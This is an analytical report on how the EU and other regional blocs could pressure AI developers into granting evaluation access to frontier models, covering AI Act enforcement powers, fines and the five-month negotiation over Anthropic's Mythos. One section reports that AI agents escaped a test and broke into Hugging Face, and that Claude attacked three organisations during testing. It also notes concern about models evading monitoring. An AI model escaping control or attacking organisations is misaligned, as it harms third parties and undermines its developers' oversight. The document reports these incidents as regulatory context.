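Singapore is an exception within Southeast Asia. In a February 2026 sample by Anthropic, it had the highest Claude use per person of any country, ahead of Israel and Luxembourg, but it has only about six million people. A Southeast Asian bloc would depend on Singapore for a good part of its L, and Singapore has the best chance in the region of getting its own deal.

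Official revenue figures can also understate a region's importance. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, and many other companies build Claude into their own software. If a hospital in Nairobi uses an American medical-records program that runs on Claude, Anthropic may well record the income as American. To threaten this income, a government would have to ban the cloud services and the medical software too, which would hurt its hospitals much more than blocking Anthropic's website.

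### What a year's exclusion would cost Anthropic

A ban would reduce Anthropic's profit by less than the revenue in the table, because Anthropic would no longer have to pay to serve the region's customers. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 58% of revenue, according to Sacra. If this spending fell in proportion to revenue, each dollar of lost revenue would reduce profit by 42 cents. The lower figures in the bottom row of the table are based on this assumption. But some of the spending is for developing new models, which Anthropic would still do if it left Africa. The upper figures are based on the assumption that it could save nothing.

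Deutscher relays a Reuters finding that 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic then planned to spend on computing over a decade was in contracts it either couldn't cancel or would have to pay for regardless of use. This would push the loss from leaving the EU towards the upper figure. But Anthropic also spent $5 billion in the third quarter alone on short-term computing contracts, which cost it significantly more than its long-term ones. By the estimates above, EU customers used about $1 billion of computing in that quarter, so Anthropic could have left the EU and stopped renting some of its most expensive machines. If it had customers waiting elsewhere, it could have sold them the capacity instead, and the loss would have been below even the lower figure.

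Still, these sums are large compared with the direct cost of working with an evaluator. In the invented example of ten small states, access cost the developer $10 million. If that were the real cost, on the lower figures Anthropic should grant access to the EU when it sees at least a one in 300 chance of a ban, to Southeast Asia at one in 60, and to Africa at about one in 40. Kenya acting alone would have to convince Anthropic that a ban was more likely than not, because its GDP is about $130 billion and it would be worth only some $18 million in profit a year.

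But $10 million leaves out the risk that someone steals or misuses a model without safeguards. Suppose Anthropic puts the expected cost of this at $500 million. On the lower figures, the EU could still succeed with a one in six chance of a ban, while Southeast Asia would need to make a ban almost certain. Africa would fail even if all of its states were certain to impose one. So market size matters most for the deeper levels of access. All three regions are probably big enough to get higher usage limits or an earlier start to testing, but they lack a credible threat.

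### Expected growth

A developer that expects a region to grow would lose more than one year's profit by losing that market. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Sacra, although its first-quarter revenue was $4.7 billion. They were paying about 50 times its annualized revenue, mostly for future sales. If investors had concluded that Anthropic had permanently lost Africa, and with it 1.5% of those future sales, a proportional cut in the valuation would have been over $14 billion. That is more than 30 times the lower estimate of the annual profit at stake.

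Investors would know that most bans end eventually, but even a temporary ban can do lasting damage if customers switch to a competitor and stay there. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. A customer that switched to a rival at the start of such a year would have spent most of that increase with the rival. Anthropic (2025) reports that its annualised revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined grew more than ninefold in the year to November 2025.

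Market size helps the EU more clearly than it helps Southeast Asia or Africa. The case for Africa rests on future demand, because its working-age population is growing quickly and few of its companies have started to buy AI in quantity. So far, though, richer countries are pulling further ahead in AI use. Between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose from 24.7% to 28.8% in the Global North and from 14.1% to 16.2% in the Global South, widening the gap by two percentage points.

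Southeast Asia has somewhat better short-term prospects. Thailand was among the countries where adoption rose most in early 2026, and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes faster adoption in Asia partly to models getting better at Asian languages. That makes testing in Thai or Vietnamese more valuable to developers. Developers' office locations also suggest where they expect growth. In November 2025 Anthropic had, or was about to open, offices in Dublin, London, Zurich, Paris, Munich, Tokyo, Seoul and Bengaluru, but none in Southeast Asia or Africa.

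Anthropic's managers may care less about a fall in the share price than these sums imply. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. It could grant unprofitable access because it thought the testing would help, or refuse profitable access because it thought a leak would be dangerous, so a bloc that relies only on its market might still be refused.

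### How quickly OpenAI complied in Italy

A European regulator has already imposed something close to a ban on a leading AI product. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for collecting such data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The authority set out conditions in April, and OpenAI restored the service on the 28th, about four weeks after blocking it.

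By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age. It had not retrained the model or rebuilt ChatGPT. These changes were cheap, and some also applied to people outside Italy.

OpenAI had good reason to fear that its dispute with Italy, a country of 59 million people, would spread to the whole EU, a market of 450 million. The Italian authority was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and every other member state has a regulator that could have issued a similar order. In April the national regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. Italy's own market can't explain OpenAI's quick response, because OpenAI had only begun charging for ChatGPT that February and four weeks without Italian subscribers cost it very little.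 Italy was in effect using the EU's leverage, and it didn't need the other members' votes to do so.

The authority also avoided the problem of credibility by acting first and negotiating afterwards. This works best when the public does not yet depend on a product. ChatGPT was four months old, and the Italians who missed it most could get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. A regulator that did the same in 2026 would interrupt the work of banks and software companies.

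Italy's success shows that a leading developer will make inexpensive changes within weeks to stay in the European market. It is weak evidence that the same developer would give evaluators a model without safeguards, which would cost more and carry risks that a privacy notice does not.

### The products that Meta and Apple held back

Companies rarely leave the EU altogether. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that OpenAI might pull out if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days it said it had no plans to leave. Meyers cites this as an example of firms threatening to withdraw and then backtracking. Companies more often stay and release new products late or in a reduced form.

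Apple provides the best-documented case. In June 2024 it said it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to European iPhones that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires Apple to make iPhone features work with rivals' products, and said complying could compromise users' privacy and security. European iPhone owners got the features in spring 2025.

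The pattern of release supports Apple's explanation. European Mac owners could use Apple Intelligence from October 2024, and the relevant rules covered the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's. Similarly, Apple launched live translation through its AirPods earphones elsewhere in September 2025 but held it back in the EU until December, citing the extra engineering that the law required. It is less clear that the law forced Apple to wait. Complying would have helped its competitors, so Apple had a commercial motive to delay and let its customers blame the EU. The European iPhone release also coincided with support for French, German, Italian and Spanish, without which many Europeans would have had little use for the features.

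Meta's record is more mixed. In June 2024 it postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, after the Irish data protection authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. The assistant arrived in March 2025 with fewer features than in the US. The regulator's request clearly contributed to the delay, but Meta could have launched a version without that training, as it eventually did.

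The evidence is weaker for Meta's open-weight Llama models. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its upcoming models that handle both images and text out of the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment, although no regulator had forbidden them. Meta still planned to offer them in Britain, which had kept almost the same data protection law after leaving the EU. Anthropic likewise opened its Claude chatbot to Britons in July 2023 but to the EU only in May 2024. The wording of the law therefore cannot fully explain either delay. Uncertainty about how EU regulators would apply the law may explain Meta's. Lobbying may also explain it, because Meta was publicly campaigning for looser rules on training data at the time and could use the withheld models to support its case.

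The most important restrictions on frontier models in 2026 were Anthropic's limits on Mythos and the US export order of June. They had little to do with European rules, and a bloc with weak regulation would have faced them too.

### When a developer prefers to hold a product back

Apple kept selling iPhones in the EU, and Meta kept running Facebook there. Each avoided the cost of complying for one product and kept nearly all of its European revenue. In the bargaining model, the developer chooses between granting access and losing the market, but in practice a developer can also keep selling its old models and withhold the new one. A bloc could punish this only by banning products its citizens already use.

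Most of the loss then falls on the region. European companies would notice if they had to wait six months for a model their American competitors were using. In January 2025, Meyers was unsure whether the missing AI services would greatly increase productivity or be curiosities like Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, which reached the EU five months late and which few people minded waiting for. For frontier models, that doubt has largely gone, because businesses multiplied their spending on them by nine in a year.

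Smaller markets face a milder version of this problem, in which companies don't bother to meet separate local requirements. After leaving the EU, Britain created its own product safety mark to replace the European one. Many firms didn't want to go through a second approval process for a market of that size, and the government had to keep accepting the EU's mark for most products. Britain's GDP is similar to Southeast Asia's and larger than Africa's.

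Developers could respond the same way to a Southeast Asian or African bloc that made testing a condition of sale. By the estimates above, keeping every Claude model out of Africa for three months would cost Anthropic between $100 million and $250 million. Releasing only the newest model there three months late would cost far less, because most customers would keep using the previous one. If negotiating the evaluator's tests took more than three months, the developer could release the model in Europe first and in Africa later, and African customers would be the first to complain about the delay.

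## Access as a legal condition of selling in the EU

Under the AI Act, which EU governments adopted in 2024, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must let the European Commission evaluate it on request. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to punish companies that refuse. EU governments therefore don't have to agree on a new threat each time they want to examine a model, whereas the members of most other blocs would.

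### From a request for documents to a recall

Four articles of the Act contain most of these powers. Article 91 covers information, Article 92 evaluations, Article 93 corrective measures and Article 101 fines.

Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the technical documents that developers must keep, along with any other information it needs to check that they are complying. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incomplete or misleading answers. It may talk to the developer informally first.

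Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and must have one of two grounds:

- to check whether the developer is complying, "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient"; or
- "to investigate systemic risks at Union level", particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission.

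The systemic-risk ground covers only models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. It is probably more useful for safety testing, because the AI Office can use it without suspecting the developer of breaking a rule or waiting for answers to a questionnaire. The Board only gives an opinion, so a reluctant government cannot veto an evaluation.

The Act is vague about what access means. It mentions APIs (the interfaces through which software uses a model) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is more specific. It lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its state during a test. The Commission may also ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, which would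 normally include a version without safeguards. It can set minimum speeds and capacity to avoid the usage limits that hamper other testers, and it can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal the tests. Outside testers have rarely obtained this much access by agreement with developers.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The text requires only that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could arguably request the withdrawal of a model it had not been able to test. Under the implementing regulation, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can also order that a model be kept off the market based on a preliminary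 finding that the developer has broken the law.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is an offence even if the model turns out to be harmless. The developer has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Developers replace their best models every few months, so a determined developer could probably keep a case going until the model was out of date.

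### Why a fine is easier to believe than a ban

Developers have more reason to believe the Commission when it threatens a fine than when it threatens a ban, because a ban would take the model away from European customers, such as banks and programmers, and a fine would not.

Based on Anthropic's 2026 revenue, a fine in 2027 could reach about $1.3 billion, even if revenue did not grow from the first quarter to the second or from the third to the fourth. Anthropic should therefore grant access that costs it $10 million if it sees a 1% chance of the maximum fine. Granting access to a model without safeguards, with the expected cost of $500 million assumed earlier, would require about a 40% chance of that fine. A one in six chance of a year's ban would also be enough, but the Commission is much more likely to impose a fine.

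A small state that copied the 3% fine on worldwide sales would not have the EU's power, because a developer can leave a small market instead of paying. On the lower estimates of Anthropic's profits, a $1.3 billion fine equals about five months of profit from the EU, nearly two years from Germany and two centuries from Estonia. Countries that pool their markets can therefore impose a larger fine before a developer would rather leave than pay, even though the formula doesn't depend on market size.

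A member state acting alone could not use the AI Act in this way. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that national authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the Act as a whole. But according to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, the Commission has exclusive powers over general-purpose models, and a national authority can only ask it to use them. A government could still negotiate with a developer or use another law, as Italy did with the GDPR, but the GDPR contains no right to test a model for dangerous abilities.

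### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 companies received requests, most of which were not already in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, explained that the Commission had left out some developers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The first round therefore probably missed some of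 the developers whose models evaluators most want to see.

The Commission's tone changed after AI agents attacked real organisations. OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was describing the law and did not threaten to recall any particular model.

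OpenAI and Anthropic got formal requests in October. Virkkunen said these covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. If their formal replies are also insufficient, the Commission will have the compliance ground for an evaluation. The scientific panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, according to the European Commission. The meeting could lead to an alert that supports an evaluation, but nobody has reported such an alert.

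According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission contacted both companies again in November to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter that month from three civil society groups, with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

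There is no public sign that the Commission has demanded access under Article 92 from anyone. It had almost certainly not done so with OpenAI or Anthropic by early December, when a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December). Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September, but under agreements with the companies rather than an order.

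The European Commission says this restraint is deliberate. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. That may be sensible, because a developer may give more in a dialogue when it knows that an order could follow. Article 92 could then be effective without the Commission ever using it. But outsiders can't distinguish this approach from reluctance to use the powers, and developers will take the threat less seriously if years pass without an evaluation.

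### Models that never go on general sale

The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so developers could seemingly avoid them easily. They could give only selected partners access to their most dangerous models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Restricting a model to selected partners probably keeps it off the EU market only if those partners are outside the EU. The AI Act counts a model as available on the market when a company supplies it for use there in the course of business, even if the user doesn't pay and there is no public launch. A developer that gives a restricted model to a bank in Frankfurt has therefore probably placed it on the market, while one that gives it only to American companies for use in the US probably hasn't. Purely internal use is less clear. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts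 models they keep in-house. The Act's preamble excuses internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, and a model that writes the code of a commercial product might fail that test.

The Act regulates models, and Anthropic itself says that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model. Once Fable 5 was on sale in Europe, the AI Office therefore had a good case for demanding the model without its classifiers. No court has ruled on this, but the reasoning suggests that a developer cannot withhold a model from the AI Office by selling only a version with safeguards.

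A bigger problem is that the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and the lawyers in Constantin's article think the exemption means the Act doesn't cover testing. Legal experts in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) also question how far the powers extend. But according to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

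The Commission has said publicly that the rules already apply before release. Developers must tell it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* also says that such models "must be evaluated" before they go on the EU market. But this requires the developer to evaluate its own model, and does not clearly entitle the AI Office to test it as well. Article 92 is therefore strongest on depth of access, including safeguards and internals, and weakest on testing before release.

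Models released before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, points out. This delay matters little for frontier models, because developers have since replaced nearly all of those released before the cutoff.

### What the code of practice adds

The EU's code of practice partly fills the gap before release. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

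Signatories agree to terms on outside evaluation that the Act doesn't spell out. They must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model as part of their risk assessment, unless the model is no more dangerous than one whose risks they have already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, they must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

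However, the developer chooses the evaluators and can argue about what "adequate" means. Signing the code gives the AI Office no right to run the tests itself, but the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Virkkunen's mention of external evaluation suggests that the AI Office is checking whether developers have kept their promise to allow it. A developer that does not sign can comply with the Act another way, but it must show that its method is good enough.

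The code may help evaluators outside Europe more than Article 92 does, because it does not require evaluators to be European. A laboratory in Singapore or Nairobi with the right skills and security could offer its services to a developer that needs an independent evaluator for the EU. It would have to compete on merit, because the code gives the developer no reason to prefer it.

### Thirty-six evaluators

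Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave that figure for the evaluation unit days before its powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported Virkkunen's earlier reply to the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The two figures may count slightly different groups. On either figure, the AI Office has about one safety specialist for each company it wrote to in August, and their work includes reading the companies' replies.

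Regulatory capacity is one of Bradford's conditions for turning a market into influence. Access to weights or a model's internal state is of little use to a team without time to study them. A small team also weakens the threat of evaluation, because developers can guess that the AI Office will evaluate only a few models a year. The office could still do one or two thorough evaluations, and a developer cannot be sure that its model won't be chosen.

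Virkkunen responded in July with a call to expand the EU's evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, aiming to have it working by 2027. In the meantime, ENISA supports the AI Office, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. The AI Office can also hire outside experts, but when it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone, but they count against experienced evaluators who do paid work for developers.

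### The price of using the powers

American trade pressure may deter the Commission more than its staff size does. Lutnick made his offer on steel tariffs in November 2025, and in December the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US trade representative then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral among others. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the US.

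The Commission responds that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own territory and that its digital rules are not negotiable. Its record gives this some support. It fined X after Lutnick spoke, and its powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule even though the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses. Yet the largest possible fine on Anthropic would be roughly ten times the fine on X, and a recall would affect American companies far more than either fine. The Commission has not yet shown that it would accept retaliation on that scale.

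A demand for access should be less provocative than a fine. It takes no money from the company, and American officials would find it harder to describe as a tax. The summer's incidents also give the Commission a reason to demand access that has nothing to do with protecting European industry. Article 92 is therefore the power the Commission can most easily use against an American developer, although if the developer refused, the Commission would again have to decide whether to impose a fine.

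Uuk cites a Financial Times report that EU leaders hope Donald Trump's losses in the November midterms will make a global agreement on AI more likely. Those losses may help with an agreement, but the president still largely controls tariffs of the kind Lutnick was offering to cut, and Congress has not changed that. The US government can also intervene more directly by forbidding a developer to give foreigners access, as its export order of June 2026 did. The developer would then have to break either EU or US law, and European fines would be unlikely to outweigh American penalties.

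### What other evaluators may learn from the AI Office

The AI Office may share confidential results with only some bodies outside the EU. Under the rule reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, the Commission may exchange such information, where necessary, with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have signed a confidentiality arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection. Any exchange must also respect international and trade agreements.

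A proposed African or Southeast Asian evaluator would therefore need both the right legal status and an agreement with the EU. A research institute without regulatory powers might not qualify, however good its security, and neither might UK AISI, which is not a regulator. States designing a regional evaluator could avoid this problem by giving it some regulatory role or by having an existing regulator receive the results on its behalf.

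The AI Office must also request only data that it strictly needs and delete them once it no longer needs them, so it cannot keep test records for partners to consult later. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), developers can also often obstruct a regulator merely by asserting a trade secret. The implementing regulation has since made this harder in proceedings that may lead to a fine, where the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and may disregard any that the company fails to justify. That rule does not apply to ordinary evaluations.

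The AI Office can still publish its test methods and any conclusions that reveal no secrets. An evaluator in Nairobi could then run the same tests through a paid account and compare the results. But the evaluator would be testing the model with its safeguards on, and the AI Office could not share its own access.

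## The EU's five-month negotiation for Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI Office would not have the power to demand access to any model for almost four more months, so the Commission had to request it. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later model. It took the EU five months to get one agency access to one restricted model, even though its market is much larger than any African or Southeast Asian bloc's would be.

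### April and May: meetings without a result

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive use. By the start of June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. Most of the first participants were American companies, banks and government agencies. UK AISI had also tested the model, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes, but no EU body had access.

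European banks were among the most alarmed. Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven and former Commission official, told Schaefer that banks rely on ageing software and are closely connected, so one failure could set off others. The largest American banks could already use Mythos to look for such weaknesses. After euro area finance ministers met on 4 May, their president, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, said Europe had to try to open channels to Washington.

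The finance ministers wanted their banks to be able to use Mythos for defense, while the AI Office needed access to evaluate it. In public, officials mostly asked for "access" without specifying which kind, so Anthropic could end the dispute by granting whichever was easier.

LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes a European Parliament hearing on 6 May that Anthropic did not attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The EU officials who attended were fairly calm. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, said her office had found significant capabilities when it analyzed Mythos and expected other models to match them soon. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already using less sophisticated models to patch their software successfully.

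If de Vries was right, the EU had a reasonable outside option for defence. But it had no such option for evaluation, because the AI Office can't determine Mythos's capabilities by testing a rival's model.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic by 11 May. He also warned that once the AI Office's enforcement powers started in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Sioli had reminded the Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August.

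Neither of them threatened Anthropic's sales. The Czech MEP Markéta Gregorová came closer, urging Europe to use its market and regulatory power to obtain Mythos "at any cost", as Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reports. There is no public sign that the Commission took up her idea. It would have been awkward to carry out, because the Commission would have had to act against the ordinary Claude models that European companies were using.

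### Why Anthropic held back

The best-documented obstacle was the US government, which had already opposed giving Mythos to more companies. One source for *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story of 28 May carried by the Miami Herald, expected any decision on EU access to need American approval too. Quartz cites an earlier CNBC report that Anthropic required US government clearance before giving the model to foreign governments. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using Mythos, and Trump administration officials were pressing for other federal agencies to have it.

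Anthropic had good reason to avoid another quarrel with Washington. It had already refused to let the US military use its models for certain kinds of warfare, and the government had left it out of a deal to put AI tools on classified networks. In the bargaining model, American displeasure raised C, the cost of granting access. The EU could do little to offset that in May, when its powers had not yet taken effect.

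If Anthropic preferred not to share the model, it could also have used Washington's opposition as an excuse. Outsiders can't tell how hard Anthropic pressed for permission, though another of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the company was working urgently to expand access in Europe.

Harry Law guessed that Anthropic also worried about leaks and the AI Office's short record, and some of the office's staff had given Anthropic grounds for doubt. LaCasse cites an April Politico report that officials there thought the office had too few people and too little authority to respond to a major crisis. In July, the Commission conceded part of the point, writing that most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU.

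### San Francisco and the place in Glasswing

Commission officials flew to San Francisco to meet Anthropic on 28 or 29 May (reports differ on the day). By then Anthropic had given the Commission what Regnier called "extensive information" about the model's risks, but not the model. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), Anthropic told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make ENISA the first EU body to get Mythos.

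The offer came so soon after the meeting that Anthropic had probably largely decided on it beforehand. Anthropic may have quietly obtained Washington's approval first, or the offer may still have depended on it.

ENISA could not use the model until the EU set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source told Agence Europe that the priority was to agree on terms for "secure access" on the European side. The Financial Times, cited by heise online, reported that the open points included how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos.

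That last point would worry any government that uses a foreign company's model for defence. Mythos has to examine a network to find its holes, and Anthropic normally runs the model on its own computers. An agency that used it carelessly could give an American company a list of its weak points. The Europeans therefore had security concerns of their own, which probably caused some of the delay after 1 June.

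The model under negotiation also changed in June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved partners. Anthropic had made its original offer before that release, so the offer presumably concerned Mythos Preview and carried over to the newer model. On 12 June, a US export order stopped Anthropic from supplying Mythos 5 to foreigners. On 1 July, the Commission said that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" following the American ban, and that it would "intensify" its discussions with Anthropic (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

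### The Commission's plan for the next restricted model

Six days later, the European Commission responded to the problem in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use frontier capabilities. It accepted that developers may have good safety reasons to restrict a model, but objected that they rarely explain how they choose the recipients.

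The plan's main remedy is a "European Blueprint for structured access", which the Commission and ENISA intend to write by the end of 2026. It will propose criteria for deciding which European authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers should get restricted models, and what security they must have in place. It should also encourage developers to tell the EU early about planned access programmes. The Blueprint will be guidance and put no new obligations on developers. Anthropic could still have turned ENISA down in April if the Blueprint had existed, but it would have found it harder to argue that the Europeans had no secure arrangement ready.

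Two other parts of the plan relate more to pooling. The Commission will draw up contingency measures for cases where a developer or a foreign government withdraws access, which would improve the EU's outside option. It will also explore joint procurement, in which member states would buy access to frontier models together. A joint buyer uses the size of its market as an inducement, so it doesn't have to persuade the developer that it would impose a ban. But a joint purchase would not remove an American export order.

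### What OpenAI gained by offering first

OpenAI approached the Commission in May, while Anthropic's talks were making no progress. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's government relations, wrote to offer security briefings from its engineers and access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work. It is unclear how soon the Commission could use the model. Schaefer wrote on 12 May that OpenAI was already sharing it, while LaCasse described talks to obtain it. By September, ENISA had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

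OpenAI's model caused no comparable dispute, partly because the company volunteered. None of the reports mentions the White House objecting, and it is unclear whether American officials worried less about the model or were on better terms with OpenAI.

The most obvious benefit to OpenAI was publicity. Regnier welcomed its engagement at the same briefing where he described the fruitless meetings with Anthropic, and Osborne could say that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI may also have gained customers. Osborne said the company had begun contacting member states and wanted to help defend public institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. Such organisations can become large customers, and one that builds its defences around OpenAI's model has less reason to buy Anthropic's later.

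The AI Office sent formal requests for information to both companies in October, despite OpenAI's goodwill. A developer considering a similar offer can therefore expect good press and perhaps some sales, but not lighter supervision.

The offer helped the EU in its negotiation with Anthropic by giving European defenders an alternative and making Anthropic's refusal look like a choice. But OpenAI also approached national governments directly, which could have weakened the EU's position the way side deals reduce L. A government satisfied with GPT-5.5-Cyber would have had less reason to support a confrontation over Mythos. This doesn't seem to have happened, since finance ministers were still demanding Mythos for their banks in late May.

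### What ENISA obtained

Regnier announced on 10 September that Anthropic had granted ENISA access to Mythos 5 "following our constructive engagement", and that the agency was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). He did not mention access for the AI Office.

Almost all the evidence suggests that the arrangement is voluntary. Regnier cited no legal power, and Article 92 of the AI Act empowers the Commission, not ENISA. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) links the access to Article 55, which it describes as allowing regulators to examine models that pose systemic risk. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 55 sets out what developers of such models must do, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

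ENISA more likely got the model for defence than for evaluation, but this is uncertain because "testing" could mean either. Anthropic's original offer was a place in Project Glasswing, which exists to help organisations protect their software. The July action plan also separates the two kinds of work. It assigns ENISA and the Commission's research centre to set up a platform to test how well models scan for vulnerabilities, fix them and respond to attacks. According to the plan, this testing is not meant to check whether models comply with the AI Act. A separate body, which the Commission hopes to have running in 2027, is meant to evaluate systemic risks for the Act.

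Participants in the planned platform are supposed to bring their own access to a model and pay their own costs, so a national agency that Anthropic had turned down could not use the platform to try Mythos.

The AI Office may still learn from ENISA's work if ENISA's agreement with Anthropic allows it to share its findings. ENISA can measure the model's hacking ability more directly than it could with a public account, because its access doesn't include Fable 5's classifiers.

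The result was modest on the other levels of evaluation access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. ENISA therefore could not influence that release. It didn't get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September with improvements in cybersecurity and biology. Neither side has said whether ENISA can read the model's chain of thought or examine its internals. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), a Dutch news agency report, adds that the two sides spent months negotiating how far ENISA could use the model, but the terms are not public.

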